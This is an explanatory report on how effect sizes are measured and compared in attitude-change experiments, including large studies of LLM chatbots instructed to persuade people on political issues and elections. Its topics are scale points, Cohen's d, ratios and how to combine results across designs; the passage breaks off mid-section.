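# Effect-size metrics for attitude change and how far persuasion studies can be compared

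## What a persuasion experiment measures

An effect size measures how much a treatment changed an outcome. In persuasion research, the treatment is a message or conversation meant to change someone's mind, and the outcome is usually an attitude, such as how far a person agrees with a statement or supports a policy. Researchers ran such experiments with leaflets, speeches and canvassers long before chatbots existed. Since 2022, many have tested large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, by having them write the message or hold the conversation. Researchers report results as points on a scale, standard deviations, shares of people or rates of winning, so a 10 in one paper and a 14 in another may represent the same size of effect in different units.

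### The parts of the experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a tax on sugary drinks. They write an agreement item, a statement such as "The government should tax sugary drinks" that participants rate from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of two conditions. In the treatment condition, the participant talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for the tax. In the comparison condition, usually called the control, the participant does something else. Everyone answers the item afterwards, and in many studies they also answer it at the start.

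Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom across three experiments and 707 political issues. Each participant was randomly assigned one issue, answered three items about it on a 0–100 scale and explained their answer in writing. Participants in the main treatment conditions then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to move them towards a fixed position. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same three items again. The researchers defined the persuasive effect as the difference between the treated participants' mean opinion in this second round and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

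Researchers differ in what they have the control group do. Some give it no message. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants used the same chat interface as the others but talked about a non-political topic such as recycling or antibiotics. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how LLMs affect views on policy proposals, a quarter of the participants chatted about travel. Half of that study's twelve topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, so merely talking to a chatbot might have changed someone's opinion, and the travel chat allowed the researchers to subtract that influence. Other studies compare an AI persuader with a human one. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "control" which comparison a study made. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) point out that their own use of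 the term is only a label for the comparator. In their main example, both groups answer a question about public spending, and the "control" group reads "assistance to the poor" where the other group reads "welfare".

A contrast is the pair of conditions whose outcomes researchers subtract, and a single experiment can have many. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points compared with the control group, but by only 2.3 points compared with the same kind of conversation in which the model was simply told to be persuasive.

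### Mean, standard deviation and average treatment effect

The mean of a group's answers is their sum divided by their number. The standard deviation describes how widely the answers spread around the mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \bar{Y})^2}$$

where $Y_i$ is the answer of person $i$, $\bar{Y}$ the mean and $n$ the number of people. Five people who answer 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 32. Five people who answer 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.6. If answers follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

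The quantity that most persuasion experiments estimate is the average treatment effect. Imagine two answers for each person: $Y_i(1)$, the answer after the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$, the answer the same person would have given at the same moment after the comparison condition. The effect on that person is $\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe it, because each person goes through only one of the two histories. The mean of $\tau_i$ over everyone is within reach, though. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything that precedes the treatment, including how they would have answered without it, and so

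$$\tau = E[\tau_i] = E[Y \mid \text{treated}] - E[Y \mid \text{control}]$$

where $E$ stands for the mean over the population. The difference between the two groups' mean answers is therefore an estimate of the average treatment effect. It remains an average: a $\tau$ of 10 fits a world in which everyone moves by 10, and equally one in which a fifth of people move by 50 and the rest stay put.

The equation depends on three assumptions, listed by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*: the randomization worked, one participant's answer does not depend on another participant's condition, and people did not drop out of the two groups at different rates or for different reasons. The last assumption can fail in chatbot experiments, since a long argument with a machine may lead some people to quit. Hackenburg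 and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment and found some signs that the losses differed between conditions. As a check, they filled in each missing final answer with that person's starting answer, which assumes that nobody who left was persuaded. Their main results stayed substantively the same.

### What the answers before the treatment are for

In a randomized experiment, the effect of a persuasive message is usually measured as the difference between the treated and control groups' final answers, not as the change in the treated group's answers. Suppose that both groups start at a mean of 43, and that the control group ends at 45 and the treated group at 55. The treated group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come without the message, perhaps because answering an item twice makes people think about it. The effect is therefore 10 points,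 which can be calculated from the final means alone.

The before-answers make the estimate steadier. Most of the spread in final answers comes from opinions that people already held when they arrived. Researchers can remove much of that spread with a regression, an equation which they fit to the data:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others, $X_i$ is the before-answer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\tau$ estimates the same effect as the plain difference in means, because randomization gives both groups the same expected starting point, but it does so with less noise. If before- and after-answers correlate at $\rho$ within each group, the remaining standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the original, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 60 percent. With 500 people in each group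 and an original standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated experiments) falls from about 1.8 points to about 1.1. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for starting attitudes in this way and say they do so to gain precision.

Asking participants for their views before the persuasion attempt also lets researchers group them by those initial views. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect across the conversations in their study of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the statement.

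Asking people for their attitude before the treatment may change the measured effect, because someone who has just answered 30 may feel bound to answer something near 30 again. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and concluded that asking twice tends to give the same results, much more precisely. Jordan and colleagues repeated the test with six short survey experiments and 13,163 American adults. In the three experiments that gave treatment and control to separate groups, effects were 21 percent smaller on average when people had answered beforehand. In one sample, telling people how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid raised support for it by 11.1 points on a 0–100 scale without a before-question and by 6.8 points with one. The revised version of their paper, *New Evidence and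 Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still reports that effects are consistently smaller when people are asked first.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend the before-question for most purposes. In the experiments that assigned separate groups to treatment and control, it cut standard errors by 31 to 48 percent, and a slightly low estimate with little noise is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. Their treatments were brief pieces of information and changes of wording, so the measured effect of a ten-minute argument with a chatbot may not shrink by the same fifth. But the finding means that two studies of the same message could disagree somewhat, without either being wrong, if only one used a before-question.

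In a between-subjects design each person receives one condition, while in a within-subject design each person receives both in turn and the researchers compare the two answers. A within-subject design requires fewer participants, but the first condition can affect the second answer. The other three experiments by Jordan and colleagues used this design, and their effects were 15 percent smaller on average than when each person answered only one version of the question, a difference that chance could explain. Liu and Zhang show that averaging the comparisons from both periods estimates $\tau + \delta/2$, where $\tau$ is the average treatment effect and $\delta$ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders of presentation. The estimate therefore equals $\tau$ only if $\delta$ is zero.

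### One result in four forms

Take an invented experiment with the design above and a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation the control group has a mean of 45 and the treated group a mean of 55. The standard deviation is 28 in both groups, and the answers follow a roughly normal curve. (Only roughly, since a true normal curve with these values would put about one control answer in twenty below zero.) A researcher could report this one result in any of these forms:

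| Metric | Value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the scale | 10 scale points | The treated mean and the control mean |
| Standardized mean difference (Cohen's *d*) | 0.36 | The same two means, with the standard deviation as the unit |
| Share above the midpoint | 14 percentage points | The proportion of each group that answers above 50 |
| Win rate over the control group | 60% | A treated person and a control person drawn at random; the treated person gives the higher answer 60% of the time |

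All four measures can be calculated from the two means, the standard deviation and the shape of the curve. An effect of 0.36 may sound slight and a 60 percent win rate respectable to someone who reads them in separate press reports, but both figures come from the same people's answers.

Scale points and percentage points are easy to confuse. A scale point is one hundredth of the range of an agreement scale, while percentage points measure the difference between two proportions, such as shares of people. In the example, 10 scale points correspond to 14 percentage points, but that ratio would change with different starting opinions. Many papers write "percentage points" or "pp" for both. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.50pp more persuasive than an older one and that the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53pp lower. The 3.50 is a distance on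 an opinion scale, and the 12.53 is a difference between two shares of claims. From here on, this report uses "scale points" for the first kind of measurement and "percentage points" for the second, whatever a source calls them.

### The range of outcomes in use

Researchers record more than answers on agreement scales. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on LLM persuasion, and its current version covers those first made public between January 2022 and October 2025. The team screened the 250 articles and preprints ranked most relevant out of almost 9,000 search results, so the survey is broad but not exhaustive. It separates direct outcomes, which are changes in a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or actions, from proxies, which may accompany persuasion but do not show that it happened.

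Even direct outcomes are measured in different units. For beliefs, one experiment in the survey had conspiracy believers rate their conviction from 0 to 100 and reported a reduction of about 20 percent after a conversation with GPT-4. Another measured how many people agreed with a propaganda claim, and found that 24.4 percent of those who had read nothing did, compared with 43.5 percent of those who had read an article by GPT-3, a gap of 19 percentage points. Attitude studies use 1–7 scales, 0–100 scales, and live debates. In one debate study, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. Studies of behaviour record donations, negotiated prices, answers in a quiz with money at stake, or whether people begin a daily mindfulness exercise. A single paper may also mix units. *Artificial intelligence can persuade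 people to take political actions* has six outcomes, including petition signing, which is a yes-or-no outcome, and attitude change, which the researchers divide by the standard deviation of the starting answers.

Proxies include ratings of how convincing a message seems, choices between two texts, trust in the source, and measurements of the text itself, such as readability. Noels and colleagues warn that people can rate a message as highly persuasive without changing their opinion. They cite one experiment in which participants who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to follow the advice, and another in which a language model's persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with human readers' attitude changes. Nearly all the experiments measure their outcomes within minutes of the message. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between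 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

The survey also sorts studies by whether the LLM was inferior to human persuaders, on a par with them or "superhuman". In the studies labelled "superhuman", researchers measured quite different things: a debate result in one, readers' willingness to act on legal advice in another, and experts' ratings of debt-collection dialogues in a third. Anyone who wants to use such results together has to work out what each number means and when two of them can be compared.

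## Shifts in points on an agreement scale

A shift in scale points is calculated with a single subtraction, but the result depends on the scale used. Half a point is an eighth of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 and a twelfth on one from 1 to 7. To compare shifts on two different scales, researchers therefore convert both scales to a range from 0 to 100.

### Putting scales on a common range

The conversion takes an answer's distance from the bottom of the scale and expresses it as a percentage of the full range:

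$$P = \frac{Y - Y_{\min}}{Y_{\max} - Y_{\min}} \times 100$$

Cohen and colleagues (1999), in *The Problem of Units and the Circumstance for POMP*, used the term "percent of maximum possible" for a score expressed as a percentage of the distance from the lowest to the highest point on the scale. An answer of 4 becomes 75 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 50 on a scale from 1 to 7.

When researchers subtract one converted mean from another, the minimum cancels out, and only the range remains:

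$$\Delta P = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{Y_{\max} - Y_{\min}} \times 100$$

One step is therefore worth 25 scale points on a 1–5 scale, 16.7 on a 1–7 scale and 10 on a 0–10 scale. The divisor is the range, though it is easy to use the number of options by mistake. A shift of 0.5 on a 1–7 scale is 0.5/6 × 100, or 8.3 scale points; dividing by seven would give 7.1.

Items also have to be scored in the same direction. If one item reads "The government should tax sugary drinks" and another reads "The government should leave sugary drinks untaxed", the second has to be reversed by subtracting each converted answer from 100. In studies where some chatbots argue for a position and others argue against it, researchers usually count movement towards the side the chatbot argued for as positive.

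### What an equal range leaves unequal

After conversion, every scale has the same length, but a point on one may still represent a different amount of opinion from a point on another.

A 5-point shift on a 0–100 agreement scale can be much harder to produce for one statement than for another, and the most obvious reason is wording. Most people already accept the statement "Sugary drinks can harm children's teeth", so a message has little room to move them. Someone who has never thought about the statement "The government should double the price of sugary drinks" may shift a long way after hearing one good argument.

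The labels at the ends of the scale also affect the measured shift. Many people will choose 100 if it means "agree", but the same people will answer lower if it means "agree completely, whatever the cost", and the same change of mind may then cover fewer points. People already at the top of the scale can't move up, which lowers the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first set of conversations partly because initial support for them was moderate, which leaves room for opinions to move in both directions.

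Coarse steps can hide a change or exaggerate it. Suppose the options on a 1–5 scale lie at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and people pick the one nearest to their opinion. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 picks the middle option both times and appears not to have moved. Someone who moves from 60 to 70 goes from the middle option to the next one up, an apparent shift of 25. These errors largely cancel in a large sample with widely spread opinions, where the mean shift comes out near the true 10, but not when most people start in about the same place. Converting answers to a 0–100 scale also treats all steps as equal, although the move from "disagree" to "neutral" may be a bigger change of mind than the move from "agree" to "strongly agree".

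Finally, some studies use one item and others average several. Averaging reduces the influence of careless answers, but it can dilute an effect. If a message shifts answers on one of three items by 12 points and doesn't change the other two, the averaged shift is 4 points. A study that used only the item that shifted would report 12.

### The Levers study in scale points

The Levers study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest body of results in this unit. The team ran its three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The total of 76,977 participants counts people again if they returned for a later experiment. Judging by Prolific's account numbers, there were 42,357 different individuals. The participants were a convenience sample, but weighting the main analyses by age, sex and education to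 match the British census made no substantive difference.

The 19 models ranged from small open ones that can run on a laptop to the most advanced commercial systems of spring 2025. The table gives the effect of a conversation with some of them, before any training specifically for persuasion. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

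| Model | Experiment | Effect in scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 1 | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1 | 8.4 | 7.9 to 8.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.6 | 7.8 to 9.4 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.1 | 7.9 to 10.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 9.7 to 11.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.8 | 11.0 to 12.6 |

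The numbers before the "B" are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with an effect 1.6 points larger. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice that, 3.5 points. The researchers assume these versions are the same size and differ only in the later stages of training.

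The team also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one this model ranked highest. This raised the effect by an average of 2.3 points for the open models but only 0.6 for the commercial ones. Giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points. To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

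In the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again after one month. The effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points in the first set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in the second. Other participants had instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, and its effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0. The conversation was 2.9 points ahead of the message at the start and about 0.1 points ahead a month later. The later gap is imprecise, because each one-month effect has a margin of error of a point or more either way, but chance would not easily produce so large a narrowing. The advantage of conversation over text, one of the study's better-known findings, is therefore well established only for the minutes after the conversation.

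### The voter study in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues applied a similar method to real elections. In the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The team also ran experiments around the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, and a smaller one with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

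*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies along with the article, and these give the effects as they stood in the drafts:

| Vote | Approximate effect in scale points |
|---|---|
| United States, presidential election | 2 to 3 |
| Canada, federal election | 10 |
| Poland, presidential election | 10 |
| Massachusetts, ballot measure on psychedelics | 10 to 23, depending on the group |

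About a third of the American effect remained after 41 days, close to the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o after a month.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap between the countries arose because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. One referee wondered whether the research design played a part, and whether persuasion works differently in two-party and multiparty systems. Nobody varied these factors experimentally, so the explanations remain open. Given these results, neither 3 points nor 10 can be treated as the amount by which a chatbot moves voters in general.

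Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, two of the referees, pointed out that an answer of 50 on the American scale could come from someone who likes both candidates equally, dislikes both or has no interest in either. They asked whether forcing people to weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect. The format could also shrink it. Suppose a voter would rate each candidate separately from 0 to 100, and her answer on the American scale is 50 plus half the difference between those ratings. A message that lowers her rating of Harris by 6 points and leaves her rating of Trump unchanged then moves her answer by 3 points. If it also raises her rating of Trump by 6, her answer moves by 6. A 3-point shift on this scale measures something different from a 3-point shift in agreement with a policy, even though both scales run from 0 to 100.

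According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

### Ten points and ten percent of people

Readers most often misread a result in scale points by taking it as a share of people. They can easily take "the chatbot moved opinion by 10 points" to mean "the chatbot changed the minds of 10 percent of people". Writers often use "percentage points" for both scale shifts and shares of people, which encourages this mistake.

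A mean shift of 10 points can result from very different numbers of people changing their answers. Nobody can move by more than 100 points, so if nobody moved backwards, at least a tenth of the participants must have moved. The share is that low only if each of them went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Alternatively, everyone may have gone from 20 to 30, in which case they all still disagree with the statement. How many people cross the midpoint depends on where they started. In the running example, a shift of 10 points accompanies a rise of 14 percentage points in the share above the midpoint.

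Scale points and percentage points are equivalent only when an item offers just "no" and "yes", scored 0 and 100. The mean is then the percentage of people who answer yes, so a shift of 10 scale points is a difference of 10 percentage points. Election polls work this way, which may be why readers read agreement scales the same way.

Specialists also write scale points as percentages. One referee of the paper by Lin and colleagues described the effects in the United States and the other two countries as "2% and 10%". This referee understood the difference between moving along the scale and switching sides. In an earlier round, the referee had asked the team to look separately at people who switched, because someone who goes from 100 to 98 has given up very little. A journalist who saw only "10%" could not tell that it meant the distance people moved on the scale, not the share who switched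 sides.

The same ambiguity appears in public summaries. *How do AI models persuade?* summarizes the Levers study for general readers. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the study with several universities. It gives the effect of personalization as "less than one percentage point". This means that the average answer was less than one point further along the scale with personalization, which is compatible with a small shift in everyone's answers. Most readers will instead take it to mean that personalization won over fewer than one person in a hundred.

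### Absolute and relative statements

Instead of giving the shift itself, researchers often give the percentage by which one shift exceeds another. If a first method has an effect of $A$ points and a second has an effect of $B$, then the relative gain is

$$\frac{B - A}{A} \times 100$$

The abstract of the Levers study reports that training and prompting methods increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27%" respectively. The 51% matches the result for a small open model, Llama3.1-8B, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points on a 100-point scale when a second model selected its replies. The same gain of about 3 points would be a 26% increase for the newer GPT-4o, which started at 11.8 points. These percentages measure the increase relative to each model's original effect, not the share of listeners who were persuaded or how far opinion moved along the scale.

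"As much as" also marks the largest of several gains. With the same selection method, the effect of the much larger Llama3.1-405B rose from 7.6 to 9.8 points, or 28 percent, and the commercial models gained about 6 percent on average. The largest percentage comes from the model with the smallest starting effect, partly because the method added more points to it (3.0 against 2.1) and partly because the same gain is a larger percentage of a smaller base.

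Mixing relative changes and scale points is worse than using either alone. AISI's summary says that prompting a model to emphasize facts increased its persuasiveness by 27 percent, and that personalization had an effect of less than one percentage point. A quick reader could conclude that the first effect is at least 27 times the second. In fact, the prompt added 2.3 points, or 27 percent, and personalization added 0.4 points, or 5 percent, so the ratio is a little over five on either measure. The summary is still right that facts matter more than personalization, but the difference is much smaller than its figures suggest, and readers can't work this out from the page because it omits the average shift in points.

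Relative figures are also easy to get wrong, and hard for others to check without the base. In the accepted manuscript, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a GPT-4o conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than a written message, which had an effect of 6.1 points, and that the conversation was therefore 41 percent more persuasive. But 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. To get 41 percent, the base would have to be about 7.2. The separately estimated effects in the supplement, 8.80 and 6.05 points, don't resolve the discrepancy, because they give a gain of 45 percent. The preprint gave the same 41 percent without a base, so its readers could not have noticed the problem. The manuscript also describes the 26.1-point effect of the most persuasive conversations as 74.3 percent higher than 15.2, when it is about 72 percent higher. The parallel figure for GPT-4.5 (3.60 points on a base of 6.9, or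 52 percent) is correct. These discrepancies don't affect the effects in points, which agree with the supplement, so it is better to quote those than the 41 percent.

### Why ratios become unstable

Even a correctly calculated ratio can be close to meaningless when the effect in the denominator is small. Suppose a weak message has a true effect of 1 point, measured with a standard error of 0.6. Estimates of 0.4 and 1.6 would both be unsurprising. A strong message with an effect of 8 points would appear 20 times as persuasive as the weak one if the estimate were 0.4, but only 5 times as persuasive if it were 1.6. The difference between the two messages would be 7.6 or 6.4 points.

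The arithmetic behind this is short. If the two estimates are independent and have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

and the size of $A$ doesn't enter into it. For the ratio $R = B/A$, the standard error is approximately

$$R\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_A}{A}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_B}{B}\right)^2}$$

As $A$ approaches zero, the first term under the root and the $R$ in front of the root both grow without limit. The approximation fails before $A$ reaches zero, because an estimate of $A$ may have the wrong sign, which makes the ratio negative.

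The Levers study shows how much less certain a ratio of two effects can be than the difference between them. In its first experiment, GPT-4o had an effect of 8.4 points and the smallest Qwen model one of 1.2, so GPT-4o was nearly seven times as persuasive. But the interval for the small model runs from just below zero to 2.5. If its effect were 2.5, GPT-4o would be a little over three times as persuasive, and as its effect approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. The difference of 7.2 points is uncertain by less than 1.5 points either way. The next Qwen model up, with 1.8 billion parameters, had an effect of 1.7 points. Expressed as a ratio, that makes it 35 percent more persuasive than the smallest one, but the gap is only 0.4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

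The voter study has the same problem. In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues describe the effects in Canada and Poland as two to three times those in the United States. A passage of their revised text, quoted in the same replies, calls effects of that size "an order of magnitude" larger than the American ones, which normally means about ten times. With rounded effects of 10 and 3 points, the ratio is 3.3. If the American effect is 2 points instead of 3, as one referee had it, the ratio rises by half, to 5, while the difference only grows from 7 points to 8.

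The share of an effect that remains after a month is also a ratio, with the initial effect as its denominator. For the GPT-4o conversations, the initial effect was close to 9 points, so the 36 percent that remained is a reasonably steady figure, with a margin of roughly 12 percentage points either way. For the written message, 50 percent remained, but the margin is more than twice as wide. These two percentages therefore don't justify concluding that reading produces more lasting change than talking.

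### The case for raw points and the case against

Thom Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or Simple Effect Size*, argued that researchers should usually report effects in the original units, and his reasons apply well to persuasion. Anyone who can see the item and its labels can picture what a move from 45 to 55 involves. Raw points also don't depend on how widely opinions in the sample are spread. If a message moves everyone by 10 points, the raw effect is 10 whether the sample spans the political spectrum or includes only moderates. Dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.36 in the first sample if its standard deviation is 28, and 0.71 in the second if its standard deviation is 14.

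Raw point shifts also reproduce well when the method stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in all three of their experiments, months apart, and found effects of 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points. GPT-4.5's effect varied more, at 11.4 points in one experiment and 10.5 in another, though the two intervals overlap. Within a program like this, a difference of 3 points between two models is easy to interpret because both are tested with the same items, scale and source of participants.

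A point of agreement is an arbitrary unit because, unlike a kilogram or a vote, it has no meaning outside the study. Nobody knows how many points of support for a candidate it takes to change one vote in a hundred, and for this reason a referee of Lin and colleagues doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would matter in an election full of competing messages. Stretching a 1–7 scale to 100 points doesn't help, because it changes the numbers without tying them to anything outside the questionnaire. Raw points are the better choice for comparing conditions within a study, or across studies that share their items and labels. Comparing raw points between studies with different questions assumes that a point on one scale equals a point on the other, and researchers rarely have evidence for that.

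## Standardized mean differences

When studies use different questions and scales, researchers often divide each difference in means by a standard deviation instead of comparing scale points. The result, called a standardized mean difference, has no unit and expresses the size of a shift relative to how much answers vary from person to person. In the running example, a shift of 10 scale points divided by a standard deviation of 28 gives 0.36. But an experiment has several standard deviations, and dividing by a different one gives 0.65 or 0.68 for the same data.

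### Cohen's d, Glass's delta and Hedges' g

Cohen's *d*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularized, has the pooled standard deviation of the two groups as its denominator:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_t - \bar{Y}_c}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_t-1)s_t^2 + (n_c-1)s_c^2}{n_t+n_c-2}}$$

The subscripts $t$ and $c$ mark the treated and control groups, $n$ is the number of people in a group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their answers.

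Pooling assumes that $s_t$ and $s_c$ estimate the same number. A message can break that assumption by persuading some people and not others, which spreads out the treated group's answers. Suppose the treated group's standard deviation rises to 32 while the control group's stays at 28. With groups of equal size, the pooled value is 30.1 and *d* falls from 0.36 to 0.33, although the means haven't changed. Similarly, Baguley notes that if large doses of caffeine make heart rate more variable as well as faster, *d* understates their effect.

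Glass's delta avoids this by using the control group alone:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{Y}_t - \bar{Y}_c}{s_c}$$

Delta stays at 0.36 in the example. The online textbook chapter *Mean Differences* points out that delta doesn't require the two groups to have the same spread. It also suits experiments that test several messages against one control group, because equal shifts always receive equal values. Its drawback is that only half the participants, or fewer, contribute to the estimate of the standard deviation.

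Hedges' *g* corrects a different fault. In small samples *d* comes out slightly too large on average, and the correction shrinks it:

$$g = d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_t+n_c-2)-1}\right)$$

With ten people in each group, a *d* of 0.36 becomes a *g* of 0.34. With 500 in each group the change is smaller than 0.001, so for most online experiments on AI persuasion it makes no practical difference whether the paper reports *d* or *g*.

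If answers follow a normal curve, a standardized difference can be converted into percentiles. *Reporting*, a training module from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's programme for reviewing research on teaching, gives the example of an effect of 0.4, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to the 66th. By the same calculation, the average treated person in the running example gives a higher answer than about 64 percent of the control group.

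### One experiment, three denominators

The running example so far uses the spread of the final answers. If participants also answered before the treatment, researchers can calculate two further standard deviations. One describes the change scores, each person's final answer minus the first one. The other is the residual standard deviation, the spread that remains in the final answers after a regression has accounted for the first ones. If the before- and after-answers have the same standard deviation $s$ and correlate at $\rho$ within each group, then

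$$s_{\text{change}} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad s_{\text{residual}} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

For $s = 28$ and $\rho = 0.85$, the change scores have a standard deviation of 15.3 and the residuals one of 14.7. Dividing the 10-point shift by these gives 0.65 and 0.68. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. In every case, the shift is 10 scale points and *d* with the ordinary denominator is 0.36.

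| Correlation of before- and after-answers | SD of change scores | *d* from change scores | Residual SD | *d* from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 33.1 | 0.30 | 26.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 28.0 | 0.36 | 24.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 21.7 | 0.46 | 20.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 15.3 | 0.65 | 14.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 1.13 | 8.7 | 1.14 |

Persuasion experiments tend to fall in the lower half of this table, because people who answer the same item twice within 15 minutes mostly give the same answer. Jordan and colleagues gained precision by also asking their questions before treatment. If the pre-treatment answers account for all of that gain, the correlations between answers before and after treatment would be roughly 0.72 to 0.85.

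All three quotients are calculated correctly, but they describe different things. The ordinary *d* compares the shift with the spread of opinion in the population. The change-score version compares it with how much individuals' shifts varied, which can matter to someone who studies change within persons. Baguley accepts that this version is preferable in some situations. But readers can mistake one for the other. Someone who reads 0.68 as an ordinary *d* will conclude that the average treated person ends up above 75 percent of the control group, when the true figure is 64 percent.

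The standard deviation of raw scores is the natural divisor for comparing studies, if only because a study without a pretest has no other. Feingold (2009) shows that designs with separate groups, designs with repeated measurements and models of change over time all estimate the same effect size if researchers consistently divide by the standard deviation of raw scores.

Researchers can still use pretest scores to make the numerator more precise while leaving the denominator unadjusted. The What Works Clearinghouse tells its reviewers to divide the difference in means, adjusted for pretest scores, by the unadjusted standard deviation of individuals' outcomes. Taylor, Pigott and Williams (2022) recommend the same for education research generally.

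Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of answers given before the message, as the experiment on political actions does for its attitude outcome. Scott Morris (2008) compared three effect sizes for studies that measure both groups before and after treatment, and his results favoured dividing the difference between the groups' mean changes by their pooled pretest standard deviation. Like the denominator of Glass's delta, this one can't be affected by the message, but it uses data from both groups.

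### Which versions can go into one average

*Combining Effect Size Estimates in Meta-Analysis with Repeated Measures and Independent-Groups Designs* (Morris and DeShon, 2002) gives three conditions for combining results from different designs. The effect sizes must all be in the same metric and estimate the same treatment effect, and the analysis must use a measure of uncertainty that fits each design.

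Getting to one metric takes a single multiplication, provided that the correlation is known:

$$d_{\text{raw}} = d_{\text{change}}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

In the example, 0.65 times 0.55 gives 0.36 again. Many papers don't report $\rho$, so the analyst has to guess it. If the analyst guesses 0.70 when the correct value is 0.85, the same 0.65 converts to 0.51, which overstates the effect by about 40%.

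The requirement that all studies estimate the same effect is harder to satisfy, because changing the standard deviation in the denominator cannot help. In a study without a control group, the numerator includes any change that would have happened without the message. A study that compares an AI with a human persuader also estimates a different effect from one that compares an AI with no message.

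The uncertainty matters because meta-analysts give more precise studies more weight. In the running example, with 500 people in each group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.064 if the analysis ignores pretest answers and 0.034 if it uses them. If a study used them but a meta-analyst enters 0.064, the study gets less than a third of the weight it should have in a precision-weighted average.

These conditions leave room for judgement. On a mailing list for meta-analysts, a user assumed that one shouldn't combine before–after designs that have a control group with designs that only compare groups afterwards. Wolfgang Viechtbauer, who wrote the widely used software package metafor, replied that one can of course combine them, but that whether one should depends on the circumstances. He recommended Morris and DeShon as the reference to consult.

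### How a *t*-value brings in the wrong denominator

An analyst can arrive at 0.68 without ever deciding to use the residual standard deviation. Papers often omit standard deviations but give a *t*-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For a plain comparison of two groups, textbooks offer this formula:

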